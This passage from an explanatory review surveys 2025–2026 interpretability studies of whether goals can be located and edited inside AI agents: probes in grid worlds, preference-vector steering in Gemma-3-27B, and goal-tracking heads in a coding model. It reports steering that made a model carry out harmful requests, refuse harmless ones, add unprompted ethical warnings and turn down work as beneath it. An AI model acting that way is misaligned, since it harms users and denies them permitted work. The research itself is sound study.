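The views disagree most about subtracting the cheese vector. On the constitutive view, the subtraction imperfectly tests a part of cheese-seeking. On the permissive view, it probably intervenes on the wrong variable. Someone who takes the comparative view would want another edit that reduces cheese-seeking while later layers still encode where the cheese is.

### Language models in grid worlds

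Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to read an agent's beliefs directly instead of inferring them from where it goes, as researchers have to in a maze. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square in grids drawn with text characters, and trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations.

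The reconstructed maps were blurry, but even on 15-by-15 grids the probes placed the goal within about two squares of its true position on average. An average of 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed maps. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that the model wasn't trying very hard to reach the goal, when it may have been wrong about where things were.

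The researchers then tried to change the model's moves by patching between pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Patching all the layers at once changed it, but only at the characters of the grid or at the last position before the answer. The move stayed the same in 144 control runs where it was not supposed to change.

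The successful patches are weak evidence about goals. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing activations just before the answer may only copy a decision the model has already made. As in the maze, the edit also targeted the goal's location, not whether the model wanted to reach it. It is unclear why no single layer was enough. Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread across layers. If so, the model differs from a network that one activation could redirect.

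In a follow-up by an overlapping team, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated beliefs and values separately. The beliefs came from probes and the values from the model's choices. They split the expected loss from a move into two parts:

expected loss = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

The gap is how much worse the move is than the best move given the model's beliefs, and the other term is how much the model would gain by knowing its true situation. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, and a 40% chance of the reverse. Going left is worth 0.6 on average, and knowing the true situation would add 0.4. If the model goes right, it gets 0.4 on average, so the gap is 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

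After the model reasoned in text, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The model's moves fit its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. These figures depend on estimated values that predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to control the model's moves. When they inserted reasoning text from a different decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text. Editing the activations during reasoning gave them little control.

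### Changing what a model prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made a more successful edit in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, and also measured what else it changed. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to score how much it favored each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. The probe's direction is their preference vector.

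The researchers added the vector to the text of one task and subtracted it from the text of the other. Over the range of strengths, the probability of choosing the first task went from about 0.01 to 0.99, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. They set the strongest value after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

The off-target effects were also large. Adding the vector throughout raised the share of harmful requests the model carried out from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it lowered the share for harmless requests from 100% to 70%, and for sensitive requests to 35%.

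In another test, the researchers gave the model long business documents with nothing unethical in them and subtracted the vector at one passage. The model then warned of ethical problems 49% of the time, which it never did without steering. When they instead subtracted the vector at an unrelated passage of similar length, the model gave these warnings 2% of the time.

It is hard to say whether these changes are side effects of the steering or consequences of a changed preference. A model that likes a harmful task more should be more willing to do it, so the rise to 65% may just result from a stronger preference. The ethical warnings also depended on which passage the researchers steered, as they would if the vector changed the model's opinion of that passage. But strong positive steering sometimes made the model turn down work as beneath it, which doesn't look like a simple increase in liking.

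The probe trained on preferences also scored true statements higher than false ones, by an average of 1.9 standard deviations, which could mean that the vector mixes belief with desire. But when a prompt told the model that it was a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher by 1.84 standard deviations. The model presumably still knew which statements were true, so the vector may track which statements the model favors in its current role. The evidence for this is not strong, because the scores from a probe on a separate text-encoding model also reversed under some instructions to lie.

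*The Value Axis* (2026) reports a similar overlap between preference and confidence. The researchers trained 50 models to prefer particular words, and those words increased activation along a direction that encodes whether a model is on the right track. Steering along this direction changed how confident a model said it was and how often it backtracked. An edit meant to strengthen a model's preference could therefore also increase its confidence.

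Gilg and colleagues also removed the preference vector from the activations. The model made the same choice 98% to 99% of the time, while removing random directions changed its choices more often. So the vector can change the model's choices but isn't necessary for them. In a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the same kind of probe predicted preferences even better, but steering barely changed the choices.

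### A to-do list in a coding model

The most recent study examines something closest to a goal in the everyday sense, which an agent can pursue by different means. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model a list of operations to program one after another, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose outputs, when copied from a run in one programming language to a run in another, made the model start the first run's operation in the second language. The transfer worked 96% of the time when they took the outputs from just before the model began to write the operation.

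The change of language is a useful control because a vector that only made certain words likelier would produce the wrong code. The result therefore counts against explanations like the fixed answer letters that Gao and colleagues found. Tests of whether the heads are necessary were less clear. The model could still largely do the next operation when the researchers cut off most of the other heads in the later layers from the task's description, but the same was true when they cut off the 122. Performance dropped sharply only when they cut off a broader set of 250.

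The model also seems to reread its goal repeatedly as it writes. When the researchers changed what the 250 heads read from the task list and kept the change in place as the model wrote, the model switched to the operation on the other list about 94% of the time. In another experiment, they copied the part of the heads' computation that they thought recorded which operations were finished. The model then skipped ahead as predicted 57% of the time, compared with about 3% for random heads.

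However, changing what the heads read from the list is much like giving the model a different list. A programmer whose only desire is to do as the client asks would also switch tasks after misreading the instructions. The experiment shows that the model has an internal state that flexibly selects its next action, but as with the cheese, the edit may have changed how the model read its input rather than its goal.

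### Goals that are not in the network

All these studies assume that a goal is somewhere inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that it need not be. They point to multiple realizability, since even a single system may pursue the same goal through several mechanisms. They also argue that the world helps to determine what a goal is. A mouse could be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus whether she knows it or not.

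To support the first argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goal edits because the classifiers may be at fault, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, and because the test compared weights across separately trained networks, while a goal edit changes activations within one network.

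Rajcic and Søgaard point to research on mice in which brain activity tracked progress through a task, without the mice needing an explicit representation of the goal. They suggest studying goals by simulating agents that interact with one another and their surroundings, and watching what behavior emerges.

The coding model partly supports them. It tracks progress and keeps returning to a goal written in the prompt, so a complete account of its goal would have to include the prompt. But the edits still redirected it, so something inside the network connects the written goal to the next action. Similarly, editing the astronaut's belief about the Evening Star could turn the ship around, although examining her brain alone would not reveal that she had been flying to Venus.
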